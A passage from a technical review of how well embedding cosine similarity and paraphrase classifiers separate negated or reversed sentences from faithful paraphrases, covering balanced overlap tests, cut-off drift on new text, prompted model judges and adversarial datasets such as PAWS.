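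Lexical overlap here is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either. "The valve must stay closed during the test" has seven distinct words, because "the" occurs twice. Inserting "not" after "must" adds an eighth, so the overlap is 7/8, or about 0.88. The paraphrase "Keep the valve shut until testing ends" also has seven distinct words, but it shares only "the" and "valve" with the original. Together the two sentences have 7 + 7 − 2 = 12 distinct words, so the overlap is 2/12, or about 0.17. This measure counts "test" and "testing" as different words, and it also counts "closed" and "shut" as different even though they mean the same thing here.

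Frias argues that this gap comes from how negation works in language, not from the habits of particular writers, so anyone who writes test sentences naturally will reproduce it. The gap appeared in Frias's own first attempt at a balanced set, written by hand, where two groups of rewrites that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

### Crossing meaning with overlap

Frias then generated a new set in which each original has four rewrites, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and high or low word overlap. Frias matched the overlaps without running any embedding model, so the models' scores could not influence the choice of sentences. The valve sentence illustrates the design, with invented cosines.

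| Rewrite | Meaning | Overlap | Invented cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve must remain closed during the test | Same | 6/8 | 0.95 |
| The valve must stay open during the test | Opposite | 6/8 | 0.90 |
| Keep the valve shut until testing ends | Same | 2/12 | 0.75 |
| Leave the valve open until testing ends | Opposite | 2/12 | 0.70 |

In this example, high overlap adds 0.20 to the score and the right meaning adds 0.05. In the natural pairing, "must stay open" reverses the meaning but scores 0.90, while "Keep the valve shut" preserves it and scores 0.75, so the AUROC is 0. If we compare only rewrites with equal overlap, the one with the same meaning scores higher both times, and the AUROC is 1. The score can therefore separate meanings perfectly at equal overlap and still rank every natural pair the wrong way, as long as the difference in wording adds more to the score than the difference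 in meaning does.

Frias wrote ten originals for each of two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are the same and one about whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. That gives 40 pairs per task. The nine embedding set-ups come from seven models, some of which Frias ran with different prefixes or vector lengths.

| Comparison | What Frias held equal | AUROC across set-ups and tasks |
|---|---|---|
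| Same against opposite meaning, natural pairing | Nothing | 0.000 to 0.040, and exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests |
| Same against opposite meaning | Overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High against low overlap | Meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

Balancing the word overlap removed the reversal. Half of the set-ups scored about 0.73 or more, though the weakest stayed near chance. Results were better still for comparing a complete reversal with a paraphrase when both share about 72% of their words with the original, which is the comparison closest to the purpose of a similarity check. The two strongest models, from the BGE and mxbai families, reached 0.90 and 0.895 on hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on constraints.

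The distances between vectors changed in the same way. When word overlap was equal, a reversal moved the vector farther than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons, but it never did in the natural pairing.

### What the balanced test means for each view

These results weaken the strongest form of the wording view, that embeddings cannot represent negation. If that were true, no model should separate reversals from paraphrases when word overlap is equal. An AUROC of exactly 0 in the natural pairing mainly reflects which sentences the test compares, rather than an inability to represent negation.

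The more moderate claim, that raw cosine follows wording, has stronger support. All nine set-ups tracked overlap almost perfectly, including those that tracked meaning well. However, the comparison somewhat favors overlap, because the gap in overlap was nearly as large as it could be, about 0.64 to 0.68. When Frias compared pairs whose overlaps differed by only about 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for overlap fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, with medians of 0.72 and 0.74 for the two tasks. The medians for meaning in the balanced test were 0.74 and 0.73. By this rough comparison, a complete reversal of meaning was about as easy to detect as a difference in overlap of around 0.1, which is roughly the effect of inserting one word into an eight-word sentence.

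The mixture also makes a fixed cut-off hard to use. In the valve example, a cut-off of 0.925 separates the two meanings at high overlap and 0.725 does at low overlap, but no single value works for both. In Frias's data, the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26) between the two levels of overlap. Using one cut-off for both reduced accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points, counting both kinds of error equally. Frias also fitted a rule that took overlap into account, but it failed on newly written text.

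The result is mixed evidence for the view that the read-out loses negation. In the stronger models, the cosine carries some information about meaning, but differences in wording affect it more. For the models near chance, cosines alone can't show whether the vectors lack this information or the cosine fails to capture it.

The evidence is thin. With ten pairs in each cell, most of the individual results have confidence intervals that include chance, and even BGE's 0.90 has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. The best two of nine noisy results will also look somewhat better than they really are, although the same two models led on both tasks. One language model generated the pairs, all short statements about software and medicine, and one person designed the study and labelled them. Half of the reversals also reword the whole sentence, so the test covers reversed meaning in general, not just the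 word "not". The contrast between the natural and balanced comparisons is much better supported than any one model's score.

### The natural pairing on a larger scale

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied the same pairing for a different purpose. On some online platforms, people write their opinions and vote on each other's statements. Software could use embeddings to predict which statements a person would support, but only if statements that express the same stance have similar vectors.

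The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of 875 real opinions as a "match", which expresses the same stance in different words, and a "distractor", which reverses the stance but keeps most of the words. One distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and "Religion has no place in politics" to "Religion has a place in politics". Its Jaccard overlap with the original is 14/18, or 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for the match. A model passes an item if it gives the match a higher cosine similarity to the original than it gives the distractor.

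| Model | People's real votes (%) | Rewritten opinions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

Guessing would score 50% in both columns. On real votes, the models did better than chance, and people approved of statements close to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of distant ones. To explain the drop on rewritten opinions, the researchers split each vector into a part that carries stance and a part that carries everything else, such as topic, wording and style. The difference between the two scores then has two terms:

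cos(original, match) − cos(original, distractor) = Δ_stance + Δ_rest

People who agree often use similar words, so on real data the stance term and Δ_rest both tend to be positive, and the cosine appears to follow stance. In the rewritten opinions, Δ_rest is negative. For the example about religion, sentence-T5-XL gave the match a cosine of 0.82 and the distractor 0.87, so the two terms sum to −0.05. If the stance term favoured the match at all, Δ_rest must be below −0.05.

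Blair and colleagues suggest that the models' success on real votes comes almost entirely from the second term. The balanced test gives a reason to doubt that the share is so large. BGE-large scored only 6.3% here, but a model from the same family separated reversals from paraphrases well in Frias's test at equal overlap. Both results are consistent with a stance term that is real but small. The rewritten opinions show that wording outweighs stance, but not how much stance contributes when the wording is equal.

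Very recent models also do worse when the wrong answer shares most of its words with the original text. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 embedding models on reasoning about categories and how they relate. Each item tests whether a model places a text closer to the right candidate than to the wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, the smallest version of Qwen3-Embedding, scored 0.739 overall but 0.572 on items where the wrong candidate had nearly the same words as the text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 0.388 to 0.155. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.564 on these hard items, so size did not help. However, the hard items were selected only for the wrong candidate's overlap with the text, and the right candidate may share far fewer words. These items are therefore closer to the natural pairing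 than to a balanced test.

The link between cosine and overlap also holds in a much larger sample than Frias's. *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding* (2026) compared instructions a user might give with the text of the on-screen buttons and fields they refer to. Across 32,636 steps and five families of encoders, the rank correlation between cosine distance and Jaccard distance ranged from 0.68 to 0.82.

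Texts about the same thing tend to share words, so a high correlation with word overlap is not in itself an error. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.57 between lexical overlap and human ratings of how related two sentences were, over 5,500 pairs. A model trained to reproduce such ratings can be expected to follow overlap, which is a fault only on pairs with similar wording but different meanings, or the reverse.

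### Other tests at equal overlap

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, kept word overlap high for every kind of change. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made several versions of each. One version replaces a single word with a synonym, so "boosted my self-esteem" becomes "increased my self-esteem". Others replace the same word with an antonym ("lowered") or a misspelling, or negate the sentence. They then tested about 60 encoders and scaled each cosine similarity by the model's average for random pairs.

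Shared words cannot be the whole explanation, because the encoders responded differently to negation depending on their training data. Those trained only on questions and answers gave negated sentences high similarity scores, which fits the earlier explanation of how search training affects similarity. Most of those trained on paraphrase data that included contradictions gave negated sentences much lower scores. Encoders trained on over a billion pairs of all kinds were insensitive to negation, and most placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the version with a synonym. Inference data, which supply the contradictions, made up only 0.24% of their training data.

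Negated sentences have slightly more word overlap, which could explain scores slightly above those of the synonym versions, but not scores far below them. Almost all the encoders also gave a lower score when "not" applied to the main verb ("that is not why it is illegal") than when it applied to a word deeper in the sentence ("that is why it is not illegal"). Both versions add the same word, so a model that only counted words would score them equally.

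The same study includes a baseline that is close to counting words. It averages GloVe vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of context. With this baseline, a negated sentence was far closer to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym was. The encoders trained on contradictions reversed this order, so their sensitivity to negation can't come from averaging word meanings alone.

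Older research found much less evidence that models represent meaning when word overlap is held equal. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared the cosine similarity of vectors for two-word phrases with human ratings of how similar the phrases were. Across all 3,345 pairs, the two measures correlated well for several models. They then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same words in the opposite order. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.81 but gave "law school" and "school law" only 0.38. Across the 410 pairs, the correlation fell sharply, often to about zero. It was somewhat higher when the phrases appeared in full sentences.

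These were general-purpose models from 2019, such as BERT and RoBERTa, that had not been trained to compare texts. Yet the dedicated embedding models in Deng's study also did poorly on sentence pairs with the same words in a different arrangement. The stronger results in Frias's test may therefore depend on the kind of change. A reversal at high word overlap usually introduces a contrasting word, such as "open" for "closed", which a model can detect. At the same overlap, a model has much less evidence of the difference when the words stay the same and only their roles change.

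The main evidence for the meaning view only partly controls for word overlap. The paraphrases that Acevedo and colleagues used could share up to 65% of their words with the originals, while the syntax twins shared only about 10% on average. Their data also lack sentence pairs with high overlap but different meanings, where cosine scores are least reliable. Their result with translations avoids this weakness, as does Wu and Khosla's result with scrambled sentences.

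### Word form inside the network

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a design that closely resembles Frias's, but for single words. They separately varied whether two uses shared a word and whether they shared a sense. For example, "bank" in a sentence about money and "bank" in a sentence about a river are the same word with different senses, and synonyms are different words with the same sense. They tested nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 words with several senses, and compared the activity of neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons at the word's position.

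In every model, a shared word produced more similar activity than a shared meaning did. They measure the difference with the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

Each term is an average similarity. If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio becomes (w − m)/(w + m). The researchers checked that the two contributions are roughly additive. A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that only the word contributes.

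In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so the word's share of the total, w/(w + m), fell from 87% to about 65%. In the largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, the ratio averaged 0.45 across layers, a share of about 73%. The preference for word form is therefore not limited to small models or to models trained to produce embeddings.

The ratio's fall with depth supports part of the meaning view. Starting vectors had ratios of 0.71 to 0.88, so GPT-2's layers seem to reduce an emphasis on word form that is already there. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that word form occupies few directions. Removing 20 directions, at most 1% of the total, reduced the gap between shared words and shared meanings by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. They found these directions by comparing words with their synonyms, so the method needs matched examples. The study covers neither whole-sentence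 vectors nor negation, but it suggests that a better read-out could discard much of the wording and keep the meaning.

### Sentence length

Length can also affect a similarity score independently of meaning. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) took 20,000 online comments of at least 150 words and cut them to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the same authors and topics, the average cosine between comments under a BGE model rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150. Longer comments lie closer to a direction that all the vectors share, and so closer to each other. Subtracting the average vector, a common correction, did not remove the effect of length in DeBERTa, a model related to BERT.

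Differences in sentence length can also matter. *ESimCSE* (2021) found that the errors of SimCSE, a popular sentence encoder, depended on whether two sentences differed in length by more than three words. A change to the training reduced the gap in error between the two groups from 1.84 to 0.71 points.

Negated sentences are almost the same length as their originals, and paraphrases may not be, so length could add to the advantage that negated sentences get from shared words. But length probably explains little of the pattern in short sentences. The increase for BGE came from making the comments fifteen times longer, whereas the valve sentence and its rewrites all have seven to nine words.

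A test can hold word overlap and length constant. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaces one, two or three words in 500 passages from two books, either with synonyms or with random words, and keeps the number of tokens the same. This design suits negation less well, because a synonym and a random word differ in far more than polarity, but the same method would work with synonyms and antonyms.

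Length matters more when results from short test sentences are applied to longer documents. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, negation and neutral edits both changed the vectors of longer sentences less than those of short ones. A model that detects "not" in an eight-word instruction may therefore fail to detect it in a paragraph.

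## Whether similarity judgements carry over to unseen text

Most of the tests so far used short sentences from a single source. Software has to compare text by new authors, on new topics, in longer sentences or other languages, and with negation expressed by "fails to" or "unlikely" as well as "not". Researchers call text out-of-distribution when it differs in such ways from the text used to fit a model or set a cut-off.

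A similarity check can fail on new text because paraphrases no longer score above denials, which no cut-off can fix. It can also fail when paraphrases still score higher but all the scores shift up or down, so that the old cut-off accepts too many or too few pairs. AUROC falls only in the first case, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off can fall in both, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the vectors separate paraphrases from denials less well.

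### Cut-offs that drift

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe an embedding as a mixture of the property one wants to measure, c, and nuisance properties such as topic, style and authorship, z. Even if c and z occupied separate coordinates, the cosine between two texts would be

cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / ( √(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) · √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²) )

Changing the length of z therefore changes the score even if c stays the same. In the bridge example, suppose the paraphrase differs from the original by only 1 on the wording axis, so that it correctly outscores the denial. Suppose also that the topic coordinate is 10 in one collection of texts and 4 in another.

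| Topic coordinate | Cosine of the paraphrase | Cosine of the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.882 |

Within each collection, the paraphrase scores as more similar than the denial. But any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase in the second collection also accepts the denial in the first. Polarity takes the same values in both collections, so the model's representation of negation has not changed.

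Cut-offs do not carry over between models either. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Yet pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 under one model and 0.19 under another. Depending on the model, a cut-off of 0.8 accepted from 17.5% to 84.5% of the pairs. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs that highly.

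Tacheny then fitted, for each model, an increasing function that translates cosines into human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, between 79% and 86% of the pairs with translated scores above 0.8 were truly similar, compared with 29% to 73% of the pairs with raw cosines above 0.8. On two other datasets the translated scores were too low for every model, and for three of the six they were farther from the human ratings than the raw cosines had been. Tacheny suspects this happened because those datasets asked people how related two sentences were, not how similar. This kind of calibration never reverses the order of two pairs, so it cannot help when a denial scores higher than a paraphrase.

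### A rule that depended on who wrote the sentences

In Frias's balanced test, the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. Frias also applied five fixed cut-offs, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on agreements and accuracy on reversals, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 with a median of 0.525, where guessing scores 0.5.

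Since software can count shared words, an obvious fix is to base the verdict on both cosine similarity and word overlap. Frias fitted a logistic rule on the balanced set that turns a weighted sum of the two into a probability, then froze the rule and tested it on two sets of rewritten instructions. It scored 0.750 on the project's own set, which Frias calls in-sample, and 0.533 on a set written by a separate session without access to the project's texts or code. Frias had set a pass mark of 0.70 beforehand and predicted that the rule would clear it.

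Word overlap explains the failure, because its relation to meaning depends on who wrote the sentences. In the project's own set, faithful rewrites had an average overlap of 0.33 with the original, and rewrites that broke the meaning had about 0.65. A rule that lowers a pair's score for shared words benefits from that difference. In the separately written set, overlap for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so it was a poor guide to whether the meaning had survived.

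The small size of these sets limits what one can conclude. The project's own set had five faithful rewrites, so misclassifying one changed balanced accuracy by ten percentage points. The separate session was also an isolated context, not an independent person. Still, two other repairs failed too. Switching to the embedding model that had done best in the audit gave 0.485 and 0.433. A cross-encoder trained on natural language inference had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

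A better cut-off would not have been enough to fix the deployed drift guard. Even when Frias chose the cut-off using the correct answers, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one set and 0.550 on the other. The guard's score ranked the pairs badly for both sets of authors. On the first and second sets respectively, its AUROC was 0.433 and 0.442 for negated instructions, and 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities.

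### One inserted "not" against one inserted article

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* presents a way to test how models handle negation across topics, lengths and languages without human labels. The method inserts either a single "not" (Dutch "niet") or a single article ("a" or "the", Dutch "de" or "het") before a randomly chosen word, making up to three versions of each kind per sentence. An added article should hardly change a sentence's meaning, but a negation should, so a good model ought to place the article versions close to the original and the negated versions further away.

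For each model and collection, the researchers computed the cosine between every altered sentence and its original. They then drew one smoothed curve for the articles and one for the negations, which they call Concept Separation Curves. To compare the two, they scaled each curve so that its values add up to 1 and measured the area that the curves share:

overlap = Σ min( a(s), n(s) )

Here a(s) is the height of the article curve at cosine s, n(s) is the height of the negation curve, and the sum runs over s from −1 to 1. For example, if s had only three values, with article shares of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 and negation shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the overlap would be 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The overlap ranges from 0, when the curves never meet, to 1, when they coincide. It is unrelated to word overlap.

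The test texts were 4,738 Dutch phrases describing job skills (nearly all shorter than ten tokens), 94 English survey questions, and about 2.5 million sentences from web pages in each language. The researchers also cut the web collections down to sentences as short as the skill phrases.

| Model | Dutch skills | Short Dutch web | All Dutch web | Short English web | All English web | English survey |
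|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF (word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| FastText, Dutch | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FastText, English | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MPNET | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
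| RobBERTa | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The best result is 0.0221, from GroNLP's Dutch version of BERT on the skill phrases. Its curve for articles lies close to a cosine of 1, and its curve for negations lies at clearly lower values.

The two Dutch short-sentence columns come closest to isolating the effect of a change of topic, from job skills to general web text. GroNLP did only slightly worse on the web text, but overlap more than doubled for TF-IDF and for LaBSE, a model built for many languages. Adding longer sentences hurt GroNLP more. Its overlap rose from 0.09 to 0.29 when the researchers included Dutch web text of every length. A third of that text still has ten tokens or fewer, so the loss on long sentences alone is probably larger. The change of language hurt GroNLP most, with an overlap of 0.81 on short English sentences. A model can therefore separate negation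 almost perfectly in its own language and hardly at all in another.

FastText, an older method that does not use context, placed the negated phrases closer to the original than the phrases with an extra article. The overlap measure ignores the order of the two curves, so curves in the wrong order could still score a perfect 0. TF-IDF reached 0.30 on the skill phrases, presumably because "niet" is rarer there than an article and so carries more weight. A low overlap can therefore come from a word's rarity as well as its meaning.

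MPNET produced a second peak of cosines near −1 for both kinds of edit, and the researchers conclude that it reacts more to the position of tokens than to their content. Cosines near −1 are surprising when only one word has been inserted. Other studies, including Tacheny's, find that sentence encoders built on MPNet agree well with human ratings, which would hardly be possible if an extra article often reversed a sentence's vector. The result may be due to how this study ran the model. The RobBERTa results cannot be used to compare languages, because the paper describes the model as trained on English but cites a Dutch one.

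Random insertion also creates ungrammatical text. "The valve must stay closed during the test" can become "The valve must stay closed during not the test" or "The valve a must stay closed during the test". Such text is itself out-of-distribution, and the vectors may respond to the error, as they seem to for scrambled and nonsense text. The researchers added a method that places negations more grammatically, but only for English. An inserted "not" may also fail to deny the main claim. The curves show how strongly a model reacts to "not" compared with an article. They don't show whether a paraphrase in different words would still be rated closer to the original than the negated sentence is.

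There is less evidence on other forms of negation, because nearly every study inserts an explicit "not". The direction from the translation study mostly carried over to words like "unwilling", but the GPT-2 heads had a tiny effect in the opposite direction on the xNot360 pairs.

### Paraphrase classifiers across datasets

Classifiers trained to detect paraphrases have long had the same trouble with unseen text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAPX*, trained classifiers on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on another. The collections included Quora questions, tweets, machine translations paired with human ones, and PAWS, which consists of pairs with nearly the same words, many of which differ in meaning because two words have swapped places.

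The scores here are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. RoBERTa, the best ordinary classifier on familiar data, scored 93.5 when trained and tested on PAWS. Training on Quora or on tweets did not teach it that two sentences can share words but differ in meaning. After training on Quora it scored 35.1 on PAWS, with an accuracy of 46.5%. After training on tweets it scored 31.2, almost exactly the score of a model that calls every PAWS pair a paraphrase.

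Zhou, Li and colleagues attribute poor transfer between datasets to the negative examples. Paraphrases are related in much the same way in every dataset, but sentences can differ in meaning in many ways, and each dataset includes only a few of them. The negative pairs are questions on similar topics in Quora, mostly word swaps in PAWS, and bad translations in the translation data. A classifier learns to recognise the kinds of difference in the dataset it was trained on.

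To test this, they trained two text generators separately. One learned to write the second sentence of a paraphrase pair from the first, and the other learned to do so for non-paraphrase pairs. The score for a new pair is

S = log P(s₂ | s₁, paraphrase) − log P(s₂ | s₁, not a paraphrase)

On familiar data, both terms help. On unfamiliar data, the researchers drop the second term and put a constant in its place.

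| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa | Both terms | Paraphrase term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Quora | 84.4 | 79.0 | 65.3 |
| PAWS | PAWS | 93.5 | 88.2 | 67.9 |
| Quora | PAWS | 35.1 | 52.6 | 67.9 |
| PAWS | Quora | 60.0 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| PAWS | Machine translations | 59.8 | 50.5 | 76.3 |

The model trained only on Quora paraphrases did as well on PAWS as the one trained on PAWS paraphrases. Over the seven transfers between clearly different datasets, macro F1 averaged 69.7 with the paraphrase term alone and 52.9 with both terms. Only the second term differs, so this is good evidence that what a model learns from negative examples carries over badly. It also fits how embedding models are trained, since the loss pushes apart only pairs labelled as non-matches. However, macro F1 depends on the cut-off, so the drop may combine a worse ranking with a misplaced cut-off.

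Newer classifiers can also do poorly on unseen text. *R-DEIM Net* (Pushp, Prajapati and Sarma, 2026) presents a small detector that compares two questions token by token and reaches 90% accuracy on Quora. When tested unchanged on seven other datasets, it scored 97.9% on a collection of frequently asked questions, 73.5% and 69.0% on two others, and close to 50% on three: PAWS, a news collection called MRPC, and CQADupStack, which holds duplicate questions from online forums. A few rounds of further training raised its score to 68.8% on PAWS and 80.3% on CQADupStack.

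Pushp and colleagues suggest that PAWS and MRPC are hard because their non-paraphrases share so many words. That cannot be the whole explanation, because detecting duplicate forum questions is similar to the Quora task and was just as hard. On MRPC, where about two thirds of the standard test pairs are paraphrases, labelling every pair a paraphrase would have scored higher.

A model that does well on one difficult dataset can also do badly on an easier one. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained a multilingual classifier on PAWS and found an error rate of only 15.2% on translated PAWS pairs. But the classifier labelled as paraphrases 46.6% of a set of clearly different sentence pairs, which people had rated no higher than 3 out of 5 for similarity.

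Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about language models in general in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They tested two model families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several unfamiliar datasets during further training, controlling for performance on familiar data. Depending on the model, improvement on one unfamiliar dataset sometimes came with improvement on another and sometimes with decline. A single test on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence that a similarity score will be reliable on other data.

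### Read-outs and embeddings on new wording

The same weakness affects attempts to read meaning from hidden states. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) uses a projection, fitted on a few hundred paraphrases, that keeps 20 directions of the hidden state. It was tested on matching short facts to their rewordings when the wrong candidates expressed the same kind of relation. Across eight models, a projection fitted on similar facts reached 81.6%. Projections fitted on Quora, PAWS or MRPC paraphrases averaged 55% to 60%, not far above the 51.2% of a random projection. The hidden states were the same in every case, so they contained the information, but the projections fitted on other kinds of text failed to transfer. This makes it less likely that one better way of reading hidden states could recover meaning from any text.

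Embedding models are already trained, so they can be tested directly on new wording. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used Google's Gemma 3 to reword the sentences of nine English similarity benchmarks while keeping the original human ratings. The rank correlation between cosines and ratings fell by an average of 3.9 points across five embedding models. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 84.9 to 79.9, and its smaller versions fell by similar amounts, so the larger model was no more robust to rewording. Across 25 languages and six tasks, rewording lowered scores by 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 on a comparable English mix.

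Frank and Afli suspect that models have overfitted to the English benchmarks and rely on shortcuts in their wording. Some of the fall in scores may instead come from rewordings that changed the meaning. Automatic judges rated the English rewordings 4.26 out of 5 for similarity on average, and people rated those in eight other languages 4.05, so even a perfect model would have scored slightly lower. A fall of four or five points still leaves most of the ranking intact. Similarity judgements of ordinary paraphrases therefore carry over to new wording fairly well, but these benchmarks contain few denials and provide little evidence about negation.

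### Similarity ratings from prompted models

A developer can ask a language model how similar two texts are instead of comparing vectors. Frank and Afli tried this with three open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, and the best of them, Gemma 3, agreed with human ratings about as well as the better embedding models. The average rank correlation was above 80 for sentences under ten words but fell to 64.5 for texts of 20 words or more, and it was 31.6 on long sentences from one benchmark.

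The wording of a prompt affects how strictly a model judges similarity, much as a cut-off does. Michail and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 whether two sentences were "paraphrases" and, in a separate prompt, whether they were "semantically equivalent". With "paraphrases", the model accepted 9.3% of the pairs in collections that contained no paraphrases and missed 11.8% of the pairs in collections that contained only paraphrases. With "semantically equivalent", the false matches fell to 1.2% and the misses rose to 41.0%. Some prompts also build in the confound of word overlap. For example, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a prompt for rating semantic similarity that tells the rater to consider word choice and vocabulary overlap as well as meaning.

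Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested seven models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They paired Wikipedia passages of one to 19 sentences with copies in which they had changed one sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or using a different name. They asked the models to score each pair's similarity from 0 to 100 based on ideas, not wording.

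All seven models gave the negated versions the lowest scores on average, whether or not the surrounding text was related. This is a clear improvement on embedding models, many of which treat an inserted "not" as a minor edit. But the scores differed widely between models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score was 18 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4 and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A duplicate filter with a cut-off of 90 would therefore flag almost all of these pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol but few with GPT-4o, although both models come from the same company.

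Scores also depended on the surrounding text and the prompt. Replacing the surrounding text with sentences on an unrelated topic raised the average in 19 of 21 combinations of model and change, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues think this is because a negated sentence contradicts related text around it but cannot contradict unrelated text. The prompt had a larger effect. Gemma 4's average for negated passages was 81 with the original instructions, 91 without their descriptions of the score bands, and 64 with the rating scale from a standard similarity benchmark. Negated passages still scored lowest of all the changes under each prompt.

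For these models, the ranking of the changes carried over to new lengths, contexts and prompts, but the cut-off did not. The design included no paraphrases, so it cannot show that a faithful rewording scores higher than a negation. Every negation was made by inserting "not", so the models may have responded to the sentence's changed meaning, or they may have lowered the rating of any pair in which a "not" had been added.

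## What happens when the wording is chosen to mislead

Similarity scores can stay high when an edit reverses a sentence's meaning, and they can drop when someone restates the same meaning in new words. Both failures sometimes occur by chance in ordinary text. Researchers also write sentences designed to cause one or the other, and these are a more relevant test for software that people have a reason to fool.

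### Swapped words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have a lexical overlap of 1 because they contain the same words. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first sentence, but their overlap is only 4/7. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) pointed out in *PAWS* that the data then used to train paraphrase classifiers had almost no pairs with the same words but different meanings. Of 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, only about 1,000 had identical sets of words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A classifier could therefore learn to label any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases and usually be right.

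To fill this gap, the researchers built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap. For some of these, a program labelled the words of a real sentence by part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation, and then swapped words with the same label. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" A language model discarded versions that read much less naturally than the original. Five people judged each pair, and 88% of the swaps in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning. To add enough true paraphrases, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, keeping versions that shared nearly all their words with the original. About 95% of those kept the meaning.

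BERT trained on Quora questions was right on more than 90% of Quora pairs but on only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than a program that always answers "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85% without harming its results on Quora. A simpler model that only recorded which words occur learned nothing useful from the same pairs. BERT was able to learn to use word order, but the Quora training data rarely required it.

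The improvement may be narrow, because the training and test pairs came from the same procedure, and classifiers trained on PAWS did poorly on other datasets. BERT also processed the two sentences together, which an embedding model does not do. PAWS provides little evidence about negation, since swapping words can move a "not" but never adds one.

### Editing the meaning itself

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, developed a method that can add a negation, and that records what kind of change each test sentence contains. It has four steps:

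1. A parser turns a sentence into a graph that shows who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a node for biting, with the snake linked to it as the biter and the tiger as the bitten.
2. A rule edits the graph, for example by exchanging the snake and the tiger.
3. A second model generates text from the edited graph, which gives "The tiger bites the snake".
4. A model trained on natural language inference compares this sentence with the original. The program keeps the sentence only if that model is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

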